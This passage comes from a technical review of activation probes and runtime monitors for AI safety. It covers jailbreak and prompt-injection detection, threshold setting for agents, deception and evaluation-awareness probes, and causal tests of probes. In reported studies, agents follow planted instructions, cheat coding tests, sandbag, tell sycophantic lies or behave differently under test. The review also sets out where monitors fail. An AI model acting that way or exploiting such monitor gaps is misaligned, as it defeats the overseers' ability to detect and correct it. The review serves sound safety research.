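| Error | Plain linear probe | Selected probe | Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
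| Harmless short security questions flagged | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Harmless long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks in long prompts missed | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation missed | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

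The plain probe averages its score over all tokens. A malicious request of 100 tokens in a 900,000-token prompt makes up about one nine-thousandth of that average, so the probe misses almost all such attacks. The selected probe first passes each token's activations through a small network. It then takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest result. This probe worked on long prompts even though it was trained only on shorter ones.

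Using the highest score can cause false alarms, because a long prompt contains many harmless passages that might score high. One variant that picks out single tokens instead of windows missed none of the attacks in long prompts but flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

The selected probe still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, a kind of input that was not in its training data. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

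The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the prompted model. Sending the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either check alone, although the error bars are wide. The findings informed the probes that Google has deployed in Gemini, but the error rates were measured on test sets, not live traffic, and cover only what users send, not what Gemini writes.

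Anthropic's system also monitors the replies. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a linear probe applied to Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations at every token to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If a running average of the probe's scores exceeds a threshold, a second classifier, based on the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the exchange. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45.

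Training such a probe is hard because the labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange and a harmless one may begin with the same sentences, and ordinary training would push the probe towards a confidence of 0.5 on those sentences. Cunningham and colleagues instead give the most weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm. The probe can then give the innocent opening of a harmful exchange a low score without a large penalty.

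In a December 2025 test on live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. False alarms therefore made up at most 0.05% of exchanges, but the figures don't show how many of the flags were justified or how many harmful exchanges got through. The system used about a fortieth as much compute as an earlier design that checked every exchange with a language model.

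To estimate what gets through, Anthropic paid people to attack the system. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one serious weakness, and no single method drew detailed answers to all eight test questions. In 226,000 attempts on the earlier single-classifier design, attackers found two serious weaknesses. With counts this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Cunningham and colleagues also found evidence that the second check adds different information. On a set of attempted jailbreaks, the scores of two separate classifiers agreed with each other more than the probe's scores agreed with a separate classifier's. Combining the probe with a small classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers.

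### Setting a threshold for an agent

False alarms accumulate when a model works as an agent, taking many steps to finish a task. If a monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten steps is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) therefore argues for counting false alarms over the whole unit of work that someone would have to review, such as a task.

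In one of Gao's experiments, an agent read tool results containing planted instructions, and a probe predicted whether the agent would follow them. Each test case consisted of ten attempts at the same task. The probe had an AUC of 0.92, but at the threshold chosen to limit false alarms to 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions at least once.

A monitor can have a high AUC and still miss every violation at a low false-positive rate. Suppose 8% of harmless cases score above every violation and the other 92% score below every violation. The AUC is then 0.92, but any threshold that flags at most 5% of harmless cases misses every violation.

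Gao also gives a formula for how many harmless cases are needed to set a strict threshold. The most cautious choice is the highest score among m harmless cases. If the cases are independent, the chance that this threshold still gives a false-alarm rate above 5% is at most 0.95ᵐ, which drops below 5% when m reaches 59. Limiting the false-alarm rate to 1% takes 299 cases. Another of Gao's experiments had only 23 independent harmless cases, too few even for a 10% limit, so the procedure set no threshold. The error rates are also specific to one version of the model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* reports that harmless updates can change the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold while AUC barely changes.

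A monitor's accuracy also depends on its training labels. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a monitor to detect when coding agents cheat, for example by deleting a failing test instead of fixing the code. On tasks where the agent could edit the tests, monitors trained only on successful cheating had AUCs of 0.13 to 0.65 for detecting attempts. Training on all attempts raised the AUCs to between 0.96 and 0.998. The best monitor combines the agent's activations with simple features of the finished files and adds 8 milliseconds. Its AUC of 0.997 compares solutions to the same problem, so it doesn't show how well one threshold would work across different problems.

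### Checking a robot's plan

*RepV* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) checks whether a robot's plan follows a rule written in plain English. One language model writes the plan as a short program, and a second judges whether the plan follows the rule and explains why. RepV then predicts whether that judgement is correct, and reverses it if it predicts an error.

To learn this, Yang and colleagues collected 400 plans, translated the rules into formal logic, and used a model checker, a conventional verification program, to determine whether each plan followed its rule. They turned each plan and explanation into a text embedding and trained a small network to map the embeddings to points in a ten-dimensional space, where correct and incorrect judgements form separate clusters.

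RepV's "probabilistic guarantee" is an estimate based on 400 further examples. For a new plan, RepV measures the distance d from the plan to the centre of the nearest cluster, then calculates what share of the examples within d of that centre belong to the cluster. If 200 examples lie within d and 194 of them belong to the cluster, the estimate is 97%. The estimate may be too high for a plan near the edge of a cluster, because it includes the examples closer to the centre.

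In one case, the second model classified a driving plan as breaking the rule "Always avoiding pedestrians". RepV estimated a 97.1% probability that this classification was wrong, and the model checker confirmed that the plan followed the rule. RepV's accuracy was at least 95% in simulated driving and on a similar outdoor robot, and at least 90% on an indoor robot and a drone. RepV's probability estimate assumes that new cases resemble the 400 examples, so it doesn't formally cover the indoor robot or the drone.

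Yang and colleagues call a plan "safe" when the second model and the model checker agree about it, so a plan to drive through pedestrians is "safe" if both reject it. RepV also takes the text of the plan and the explanation as input, not the activations of the model that wrote the plan, so it can't show what that model represented internally.

When any monitor raises an alarm, someone still has to decide how to respond. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and finds that runtime monitoring is the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, but that its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. In one study it cites, a system blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents handling transactions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed.

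## Does the probe detect the concept or something that goes with it?

A requirement about octagons is in practice a requirement about whatever the octagon probe responds to. Concept alignment is the degree to which a probe responds to the intended concept rather than to things correlated with it. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues distinguish visible failures of alignment from hidden ones. If no weighted sum of the activations can pick out octagons, the probe does badly on new photographs and the engineer notices. But if most octagons in the photographs stand on roadside poles, a probe that responds to poles can still be accurate on similar photographs, because poles predict octagons there too.

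### When "octagonal" partly means "on a pole"

Suppose the octagon probe's score is 0.6 × octagon + 0.4 × pole, where the strength of each concept runs from 0 to 1. The probe reports an octagon when the score is above 0.5. A round sign has an octagon strength of 0.3 because a circle looks a little like an octagon.

| Scene | Octagon | Pole | Score | Octagon reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign on a pole | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | yes |
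| Stop sign held at an angle by a road worker | 0.7 | 0 | 0.42 | no |
| Round red no-entry sign on a pole | 0.3 | 1 | 0.58 | yes |
| Red car | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | no |

The requirement "red and octagonal implies stop sign" now wrongly covers the no-entry sign. A network that correctly outputs "no entry" violates the requirement, and an engineer who retrains the network on this violation teaches it to misread the sign. The requirement also doesn't cover the road worker's stop sign, so the network can output anything for that scene and still pass.

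A network violates the requirement "stop sign implies octagonal" if it correctly recognises the road worker's sign as a stop sign, but satisfies it if it mistakes the no-entry sign for one.

A proof doesn't show whether the probe detects octagons or poles, because the verifier would check the same inequality if the engineer renamed the probe "on a pole". An ordinary test shows little more. If 97 of 100 test octagons stand on poles, missing the other three lowers accuracy on a balanced set of 200 photographs by only 1.5 percentage points.

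*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes a similar problem in a network that learned its own concepts from real dash-camera images, without labels. The concepts mostly captured the background and missed red lights and stop-lights. Training the network to contrast images with one another reduced the problem but did not remove it.

### A horse probe trained without horses

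Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues measured how much of a probe's accuracy can come from correlated features. They started with their ordinary probes for 148 objects in ResNet50. To build a second horse probe, for example, they ran the first one on images without horses until it had wrongly reported a horse in 50 of them. They then trained the second probe only on images without horses, using those 50 as positive examples and the first probe's horse-free training images as negative ones.

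On the same new images, half of which contained the object, the ordinary probes were right 81% of the time on average and the probes built from mistakes were right 74% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so features that merely accompany an object are enough to achieve 24 of the 31 percentage points that an ordinary probe gains over guessing.

The two directions were also similar, with an average cosine of 0.62. For comparison, the directions for "sink" and "toilet", two objects that often appear in the same room, have a cosine of 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that a significant part of ordinary probes' accuracy comes from spurious correlations.

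The accuracy figure supports this better than the cosine similarity does. Some of that similarity comes from the procedure, because both probes were trained on the same negative images and the first probe selected the second one's positive images. Some of the correlated features may also not be scenery. If the horse probe mistakes some cows for horses, the second probe can learn "large four-legged animal", which is much closer to "horse" than "pasture" is. A requirement about horses would still cover the wrong images if the horse probe detected either of these instead.

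Images generated to produce the strongest response from a probe show some of what it has learned. The images for the car probe contained vegetation and stretches of road. These features became much fainter when the researchers subtracted the part of the car direction shared with the probe built from mistakes. Maps of the image regions that raised the "building" score often highlighted the upper corners, perhaps because sky there indicates an outdoor scene.

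### Three measures of alignment

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three measures to report alongside accuracy. One is hard accuracy, which is the probe's accuracy after replacing each test image's background with a random image that doesn't contain the object. A horse probe that relies on pasture should fail when the horse appears against a different background.

A linear probe's score is a sum, so the researchers can calculate how much each region of the image contributes to it. The segmentation score is the share of all positive contributions that comes from inside hand-drawn outlines of the objects.

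The third measure, augmentation robustness, checks whether the reading stays the same when the image changes but the object remains. The researchers flip the image, remove its colour, add noise or replace the background, and record the change in the activations, Δz. For a direction v of length 1, the robustness is

R = 1 − average of |v · Δz| / ‖Δz‖

A value of 1 means that none of the change lies along the probe's direction. A high value doesn't by itself show that the probe detects the concept, because a random direction in a space of tens of thousands of activations would score above 0.99. The ordinary probe scores 0.938 when the background changes, so it is more sensitive to backgrounds than a random direction would be.

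The researchers compared several ways of building a probe. One uses the outlines to train the probe to mark where the object is. Another, pooling, gives each feature the same weight everywhere in the image, so the probe can't learn a special rule for the upper corners.

| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9% | 55.1% | 0.161 |
| Class means | 80.4% | 53.5% | 0.143 |
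| Trained on outlines | 63.3% | 59.0% | 0.231 |
| Ordinary, pooled | 84.8% | 57.1% | 0.186 |
| Trained on outlines, pooled | 72.8% | 60.7% | 0.225 |
| Average of ordinary and outline directions, pooled | 84.8% | 58.6% | 0.205 |

Pooling improved both ordinary and hard accuracy for every design. The pooled probe trained on outlines had the highest hard accuracy, but that was only 60.7%, about 11 points better than guessing. Some of the drop from ordinary to hard accuracy may come from the editing, since ResNet50 itself may recognize a horse less reliably when it is pasted into a kitchen. Even so, someone choosing a probe by ordinary accuracy would rank the pooled outline probe near the bottom.

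More training images helped the ordinary and outline probes, but not the class-means probe. If 99 of 100 horses stand on grass, the one exception hardly changes the class mean, but training can adjust a fitted probe's weights to classify that image correctly.

Outlines are also unavailable for many of the concepts that matter for safety. A horse has an outline, but "is a false claim" doesn't.

### Format and wording in language models

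In a language model, the thing that goes with the concept is often the format of the text. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-14B to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (abductive reasoning looks for the best explanation of some facts), using 250 questions of each type. The probe at layer 32 of 40 was right every time. But each type of question came from its own benchmark, and a probe trained to name the benchmark was also right every time.

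The researchers then estimated the part of the activations that they could predict from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response, and subtracted it. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, no better than guessing among three types. They conclude that the separation came entirely from format.

The experiment can't show whether the original probe responded to the benchmark or to the type of reasoning. The two coincide in every example, so subtracting the effect of one also subtracts the effect of the other. Accuracy would have fallen to about a third even if the probe had responded only to the type of reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that they may have removed genuine signal. The experiment does show that the original 100% accuracy wasn't evidence that the probe detected the type of reasoning.

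Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated format from concept more carefully. The concept was whether a prompt is a test of the model or an ordinary request, which matters because a model that recognises tests might behave well only during them. Researchers usually train probes for this concept on benchmark questions and everyday chats, which also differ in format. Devbunova trained such a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then rewrote everyday requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests. Rewriting requests in an academic tone while keeping their structure had almost no effect.

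Devbunova then trained a second probe on tests and requests, each in both structured and casual formats. It misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests and recognised all of the casual test prompts, whereas the first probe had recognised none of them.

The second probe's apparent improvement may come partly from learning to recognise a single collection of dialogues, because all the casual test prompts came from it. The probe also classified none of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, as tests. This isn't clearly an error, since a harmful request need not look like a test to the model, but it means an engineer couldn't use the probe to detect safety tests.

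Even when the format is controlled, the result can depend on wording. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six ways to announce a test and six to present ordinary use, then put identical tasks inside all 36 pairs. Noël calculated directions for the same concept from each pair by subtracting class means. Two directions from the same pair but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had a cosine of only 0.37 on average. Adding tasks would therefore make each direction more precise without bringing directions from different pairs closer together.

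Changing the wording of the sentences used to build a probe can reverse a conclusion. Across four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, the correlation between model size and the probe's score was +0.94 when ordinary use was worded one way and −0.82 when it was worded another way. The meaning of a term such as "the model registers a test" in a requirement therefore depends on those sentences. Noël's results suggest building the probe from many wordings, which is seldom done now.

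### Probes for deception

A deception probe can respond to false statements, acting or particular instructions rather than to an attempt to mislead someone. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two existing probes for Llama-3.3-70B on harmless text. One probe was built from pairs of instructions to be honest or dishonest, and the other from role-play in which a character has a reason to lie.

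Both probes falsely detected deception in 87 to 100% of sarcastic remarks, answers in a game of "wrong answers only", and lines recited by an actor in rehearsal. Their false alarm rates were below 36% when the model translated or paraphrased a character's lie or spoke as an alien visitor. When the model spoke as a medieval peasant with mistaken beliefs, the role-play probe gave false alarms on 96% of replies and the instruction probe on 4%.

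Whether these responses are errors depends on the concept the probe is meant to detect. The instruction "wrong answers only" produces false claims, so a probe for "is a false claim" should respond to them. But a requirement to stop the model whenever it registers *deception* would block a party game and a theatre rehearsal. An engineer has to decide which of these concepts the requirement needs before judging the probe.

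*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues, by contrast, that probes built from pairs of instructions do capture the intent to deceive. Its main evidence is that the choice of system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, explains 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, while the choice of training data explains 2.5%. But a probe that responded to the wording of its instructions would also depend heavily on the choice of instructions, so these figures aren't evidence for intent over wording. The sarcasm and rehearsal results are more direct evidence against the intent explanation.

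There is better evidence that the activations encode something more general than wording. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that truth probes transfer well between most domains, including definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics, but fail on some kinds of lying, such as sycophantic lies that tell users what they want to hear. The paper concludes that some directions in a model track truth broadly and others only within one domain. A probe trained on a narrow set of examples could pick up either kind.

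### Unfamiliar data as a choice of subspace

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, studied how a probe ends up with the narrower kind of direction. They trained a deception probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 231 role-play replies, then tested it on three other sets. In the first, the model plays a trader who has used inside information and decides whether to report it honestly. In the second, the trader has already hidden this and is asked to confirm that nothing happened. In the third, called sandbagging, the model is instructed to underperform on some tasks. The probe's AUC was 0.706 on the reports, 0.874 on the confirmations and 0.606 on sandbagging.

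The activations did contain the missing information. Yoo and Skapars used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the training activations vary most, and kept the first 100 components. Probes trained on each new set using only these components had AUCs between 0.87 and 0.95. These probes may have learned the shortcuts of their own sets, so the figures don't prove alignment.

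The researchers then tested whether a probe trained on the role-play data would work better with fewer components. They added components one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved the AUC on labelled examples from the new set. The weights still came only from role-play. With about 15 components, the AUC on the trader's reports rose from 0.706 to 0.929 on examples not used to select components. With about 14, the AUC on sandbagging rose from 0.606 to 0.832. A probe therefore transfers much better when it is restricted to a small subspace, the set of points reachable using only the chosen components.

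Selecting components by simple rules didn't find this subspace. The components with the most variation worked much worse on the two harder sets, and those with the largest weights in the original probe transferred about as badly as the full probe. One heavily weighted component mainly separated replies containing an explicit "No" from admissions. That distinction works well on role-play questions, but a lie in a written report needn't contain "No".

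In practice, nobody has labelled examples of the unfamiliar cases, so Yoo and Skapars also tried a method that doesn't need them. For each component, a language model read the role-play examples at its two extremes, described the difference between them and rated how likely that difference was to help detect deception elsewhere. They kept the 19 components that received the highest rating in two separate runs. One of these components contrasted denying or deflecting with giving specific details.

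This raised the AUC to 0.881 on the trader's reports, closing 78% of the gap to the version that used labels. On sandbagging the AUC reached only 0.662, closing 25% of it. The method is promising because a person can read the descriptions and reject a component that responds to "No". But the study covers one model and one training set, and the AUC on sandbagging is far too low for a safety requirement about it.

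### How far better examples help

Researchers usually attribute these failures to poor training examples and expect better ones to fix them. For the octagon probe, this means adding poles without octagons and octagons without poles. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggest adding such difficult negative examples but leave it to future work. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most informative test for language models.

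Researchers suspected that probes for lying partly detect disobedience, because models usually learn to be honest and obedient together. To separate lying from disobedience, they told the model to put its answers to sums in square brackets and gave it two possible answers to 7 + 6. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, and the false one, "[11]", follows it.

A second test used personas with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. In the easy version, true answers follow a prompt to be a helpful assistant and false ones follow the persona's prompt, so a probe can succeed by detecting the prompt. In the hard version, both kinds of answer follow the persona's prompt. The table gives AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

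| Training examples for the probe | Personas, easy | Personas, hard | Brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest answers, then "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| 129,776 truthful and dishonest replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false facts, plus true answers that disobey | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first three probes look almost equally good on the easy test, but all of them nearly always rate "(13)" as more dishonest than "[11]". The probe with by far the most training examples does worst, so a larger dataset doesn't necessarily remove a confound.

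The last probe was von Klinski and colleagues' own. Its extra examples tell the model to answer every question with "No", then ask whether oxygen has the symbol O, so a truthful answer disobeys the instruction. These examples raised the AUC on the brackets test from 0.105 to 1.000. The researchers designed them to remove this confound, so the perfect score isn't surprising. The improvement on the hard persona test, from 0.885 to 0.976, is better evidence because the training data contained no personas.

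The same study also shows that passing tests for three known confounds doesn't rule out another that nobody has identified. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on the brackets test and on two others, which checked for the effects of how likely an answer is and whether it matches a persona's private belief. But it scored 0.171 on the hard persona test. The study's own probe also performed poorly in some cases, with an AUC of 0.693 on Gemma 3 27B when the model played a wizard from the Harry Potter books.

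Counterfactual pairs can help answer this without a list of suspected confounds. The two inputs in each pair differ in the concept but are otherwise as similar as possible. *CG-Probes* (2026) used such pairs to test probes on embeddings of patients' questions. For two concepts, changing the concept moved the probe's reading 3.7 and 6.2 times as far as a paraphrase that kept the concept the same. The reading moved in the expected direction in 94 to 99% of cases. These are good results, although paraphrasing alone still moved the readings.

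The same test would show that the octagon probe also responds to the sign's pole. Replacing the octagonal sign with a round one, while keeping the pole, lowers the score from 1.00 to 0.58. Removing the pole and keeping the octagon lowers it to 0.60. The pole therefore affects the score almost as much as the shape does, which neither a proof nor a high accuracy would have shown. An engineer has to suspect the pole before running this check, but comparing the effect of changing the shape with the effects of many arbitrary edits could reveal that some other part of the scene matters too.

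In text, the strictest comparison keeps every word the same and changes only whether the statement is a lie. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 conversations from 28 sources and used about 153,000 of them to train probes. Half of all the conversations contained a statement that the model should know to be false, and they controlled for length and number of messages. They then used two models with different hidden goals. Both models denied having a goal that only one of them had, so the denial was a lie from one model and true from the other.

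The probe distinguished the two models with an AUC of 0.995, although the text was the same. Because wording can't explain this result, it is much stronger evidence of alignment than accuracy on ordinary examples. But the models have different weights, so the probe could be responding to another difference, such as how familiar each model is with the goal. The probe is also a small transformer that reads six layers, so a verifier would have to analyse it as another network, whereas a linear probe adds only one inequality.

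## Does the network use what the probe reads?

A probe can detect the right concept perfectly and still give no information about why the network produced its output. Suppose an image classifier has two activations at the probed layer. The activation z₁ is 1 when the image contains an octagon and 0 when it doesn't, and z₂ does the same for the word "STOP". Later layers output "stop sign" whenever z₂ is above 0.5 and ignore z₁. A probe on z₁ detects octagons perfectly, and if every stop sign in the photographs is an octagon with lettering, the network also meets the requirement "stop sign implies octagonal" on all of them. But the network doesn't use z₁ to produce its output, so if an engineer sets z₁ to 0 while the network processes a stop sign, the output is still "stop sign".

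Information is decodable if a probe can read it from the activations. Causal use is a stronger property that requires the output to depend on the direction the probe reads. Even a perfectly accurate probe can't establish causal use, because it only reads the activations. To establish it, researchers have to change the activations and check how the output changes.

### Removing a direction or swapping its value

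*Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced a removal test for language models. The researchers erased a property, such as each word's part of speech, from the activations. They then let the model finish its computation and measured how its word predictions changed. To remove a single direction d of length 1, *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses the formula

h′ = h − ((h − μ) · d) d

Here h is the embedding, μ is the average embedding, and h′ is what the later layers receive instead of h. If the average reading along d is 1 and an image's reading is 3, the formula subtracts 2d from h. Every input then has the same reading along d, and the part of its embedding perpendicular to d is unchanged.

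A change in the output is weak evidence on its own, because any damage to the activations could cause one. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) sets out four conditions. The model must contain the information, and it must perform worse without it. Removing the information must reduce performance more than removing an equal amount of random information. Putting the information back must bring performance close to its original level.

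Removal tests whether the network needs the information. To test whether changing the information is enough to change the output, *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes copying activations between two inputs, one with the property and one without. For a single direction v of length 1, the engineer gives the base input the reading of the source input:

h′ = h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base) v

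In the stop-sign network, replacing z₁ for a photograph of a stop sign with z₁ from a photograph of a van does not change the output, but replacing z₂ in the same way stops the network from classifying the photograph as a stop sign.

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured how well such interventions do what researchers intend. They gave the language model BERT sentences such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door", where the verb should be "locks" because "boy" is singular. An intervention meant to make BERT represent the subject as plural should be complete, so that a separately trained probe now reads "plural" for the subject, and selective, so that the reading for "keys" stays the same.

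Every method tested did better on one condition at the expense of the other, and none was reliable in every layer. In all layers, setting the subject's grammatical number to the opposite value was more reliable than removing it. One plausible reason is that ordinary text never puts the model in a state where the subject has no number. So if removal leaves the output unchanged, it may have removed too little, and if the output changes, removal may have damaged something else.

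Researchers can also use swaps to find the direction. Distributed alignment search (DAS) starts with a random direction and performs many swaps along it. It compares each output with the one expected from the source's value and adjusts the direction to reduce the error. DAS is a useful reference point for judging probes because it optimizes the direction only for its effect on the output, while probes are trained for accurate readings.

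### Why an accurate probe can point the wrong way

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, used DAS in this way and found that the most accurate probe can have no effect at all. They studied probes that predict a number, such as a person's year of birth. Along each principal component of the activations, the probe's weight is

w = cov / (variance + λ/n)

In this formula, cov is the covariance between the target and the activations along that component, the variance is that of the same activations, and n is the number of examples. The constant λ penalizes large weights, and setting it to 0 gives ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a line.

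Components that hardly vary cause the trouble. Suppose there are 10,000 examples and the target has a spread (standard deviation) of 1. One component has a spread of 0.001, and the network doesn't use it. Its true covariance with the target is zero, but its sample covariance will typically be about 0.001 × 1 / √10,000, or 0.00001. Another component, which the network does use, has a spread of 1 and a covariance of 0.5.

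| Component | Variance | Covariance | Weight with no penalty | Weight with λ/n = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused | 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 10 | 0.001 |
| Used | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.495 |

Without a penalty, the probe gives the component that the network ignores 20 times the weight of the one it uses. This barely affects the probe's readings, because on a typical example the unused component contributes about 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 to the prediction and the used one contributes about 0.5. But the probe's direction is 87 degrees away from the used component, so a swap along that direction transfers only about 0.25% of the two inputs' difference in the used component, and the output hardly moves. The penalty fixes this almost completely by adding 0.01 to each component's variance. This makes the unused component's variance of 0.000001 about 10,000 times larger but barely changes the used component's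 variance of 1.

Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with 8,000 names of people born between 1900 and 1999. The prompt was "[name] was born in 19", so the model's next digit gives the decade. They took the layer 8 activations at the end of the name. In each test they chose two people, for example one born in the 1920s and one in the 1980s, and replaced the first person's reading along the direction with the second person's. If the model uses that direction for birth year, its answer should move from 2 towards 8. The intervention loss is the average squared difference between the model's expected digit after the swap and the second person's true digit.

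| Direction | Error in reading birth year | Intervention loss | Angle from the DAS direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe with no penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Probe with penalty | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

Always guessing the average year would score 1 on the scale of the second column. The probe with no penalty reads birth year best, but a swap along its direction gives the same loss as no swap. The DAS direction controls the answer best, although it reads birth year worst.

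The penalised probe largely ignored the component with the highest variance, whose variance was about 6,700 times that along the probe's own direction, so it wasn't simply following whichever component varied most. The researchers also tried about a dozen values of the penalty strength λ. The intervention loss fell until λ reached 10,000 and then rose, so a larger penalty isn't always better.

In Llama-2-7B, an ordinary test on new examples exposes the bad probe. When the researchers kept a fifth of the names out of training, the unpenalised probe's error rose from 0.05 on the training names to 0.38 on the held-out names, while the penalised probe's error rose only from 0.27 to 0.28.

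The same test fails on the second network they studied, a small transformer that predicts symbols from a simple random process. The probe with no penalty had about a tenth of the penalised probe's error on held-out sequences, but changing the activations along its directions had almost no effect on the output. The main analysis of this network used every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, so the misleading covariance can't come from sampling noise, and Emneby and colleagues leave its source open.

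The remedy is only partial. At an intervention loss of 7.1, the model's answer still typically misses the intended decade by 2.7 decades, compared with 3.7 for no swap. The language-model result comes from one model, and the theory covers probes that predict a quantity, while most safety probes answer yes or no. The researchers prove that leaving out the penalty is risky, but they don't prove that a penalised probe will find what the network uses.

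They advise choosing the λ with the lowest intervention loss, which requires knowing the right output after each swap. For birth years, the right output is the second person's decade. For "is a false claim", someone would first have to decide what a chatbot should write when its activations represent its own draft as false.

### Directions that read well and steer badly

When λ is very large, the weights become proportional to the covariances, which for a yes-or-no concept gives the direction between the class means. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, moved step by step from a fitted probe to this class-mean direction in three language models. At each step they measured how well the direction read a concept and how strongly it steered the model, meaning how much the output changed when they added the direction to the activations. For a fair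 comparison, they scaled the added directions so that each disturbed the model's predictions on neutral sentences equally.

The best probes for truthfulness and sentiment had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while the class-mean directions had 0.60 to 0.89. But the best truthfulness probe was worse for steering, shifting the model's preference between true and false answers only 21 to 64% as much as the class means did. Directions closer to the class means steered better in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, though for sentiment the best probe steered about as well as the class means.

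A probe's reading doesn't even establish whether adding the probe's direction would make the model express the concept more or less. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) computed class-mean directions in attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. Some of these directions separated texts with and without a concept well, yet adding them reliably made the model express the concept less. The researchers found such directions in three models and across five concepts, and devised a way to identify them from their effect on later heads, without generating text. Reversing the identified directions improved an existing steering method in 27 of 30 experiments, by between 0.9% and 138%.

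In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) tested a case relevant to safety by asking Gemma 2-2B about real and invented places, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A probe told the two apart with an AUC of 1.000 from layer 5 onwards. But when they added the class-mean direction for "invented", the model refused less often and made up more answers. For a simpler behaviour, wrapping output in code formatting marks, one direction both detected the behaviour and switched it off in every query, while none of 100 random directions did.

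There is also evidence that a model uses an internal representation of confidence to decide whether to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with an extra option to abstain. They computed a class-mean direction from high-confidence and low-confidence questions and scaled it to a few per cent of the activations' size. Adding this direction to the activations made the model abstain less often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect.

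However, the direction may not represent confidence alone. Kumaran and colleagues sorted the questions by the model's confidence in its best answer minus its confidence in abstaining. Their direction therefore partly separates questions on which the model was close to abstaining from the others, and it would be surprising if the direction had no effect on abstention.

### Taking a truth probe apart

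A probe's direction can also mix parts that drive the output with parts that don't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) separated these parts in a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B. They gave the model factual statements, told it to answer incorrectly and had it reply "True" or "False". The probe distinguished true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98.

The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into 16,384 features. They ranked the features twice, first by how closely each one aligned with the probe's direction and then by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings, though chance would give two or three. The researchers then removed features that ranked highly on both lists ("shared"), features that ranked highly only for the probe, and random features, and counted how often the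 model's answer flipped.

| Features removed | Main test | Average of five repeats | Held-out statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 13–27% | 10.5% | 12.2% |
| Probe-only | 6% | 5.9% | 8.5% |
| Random | 1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

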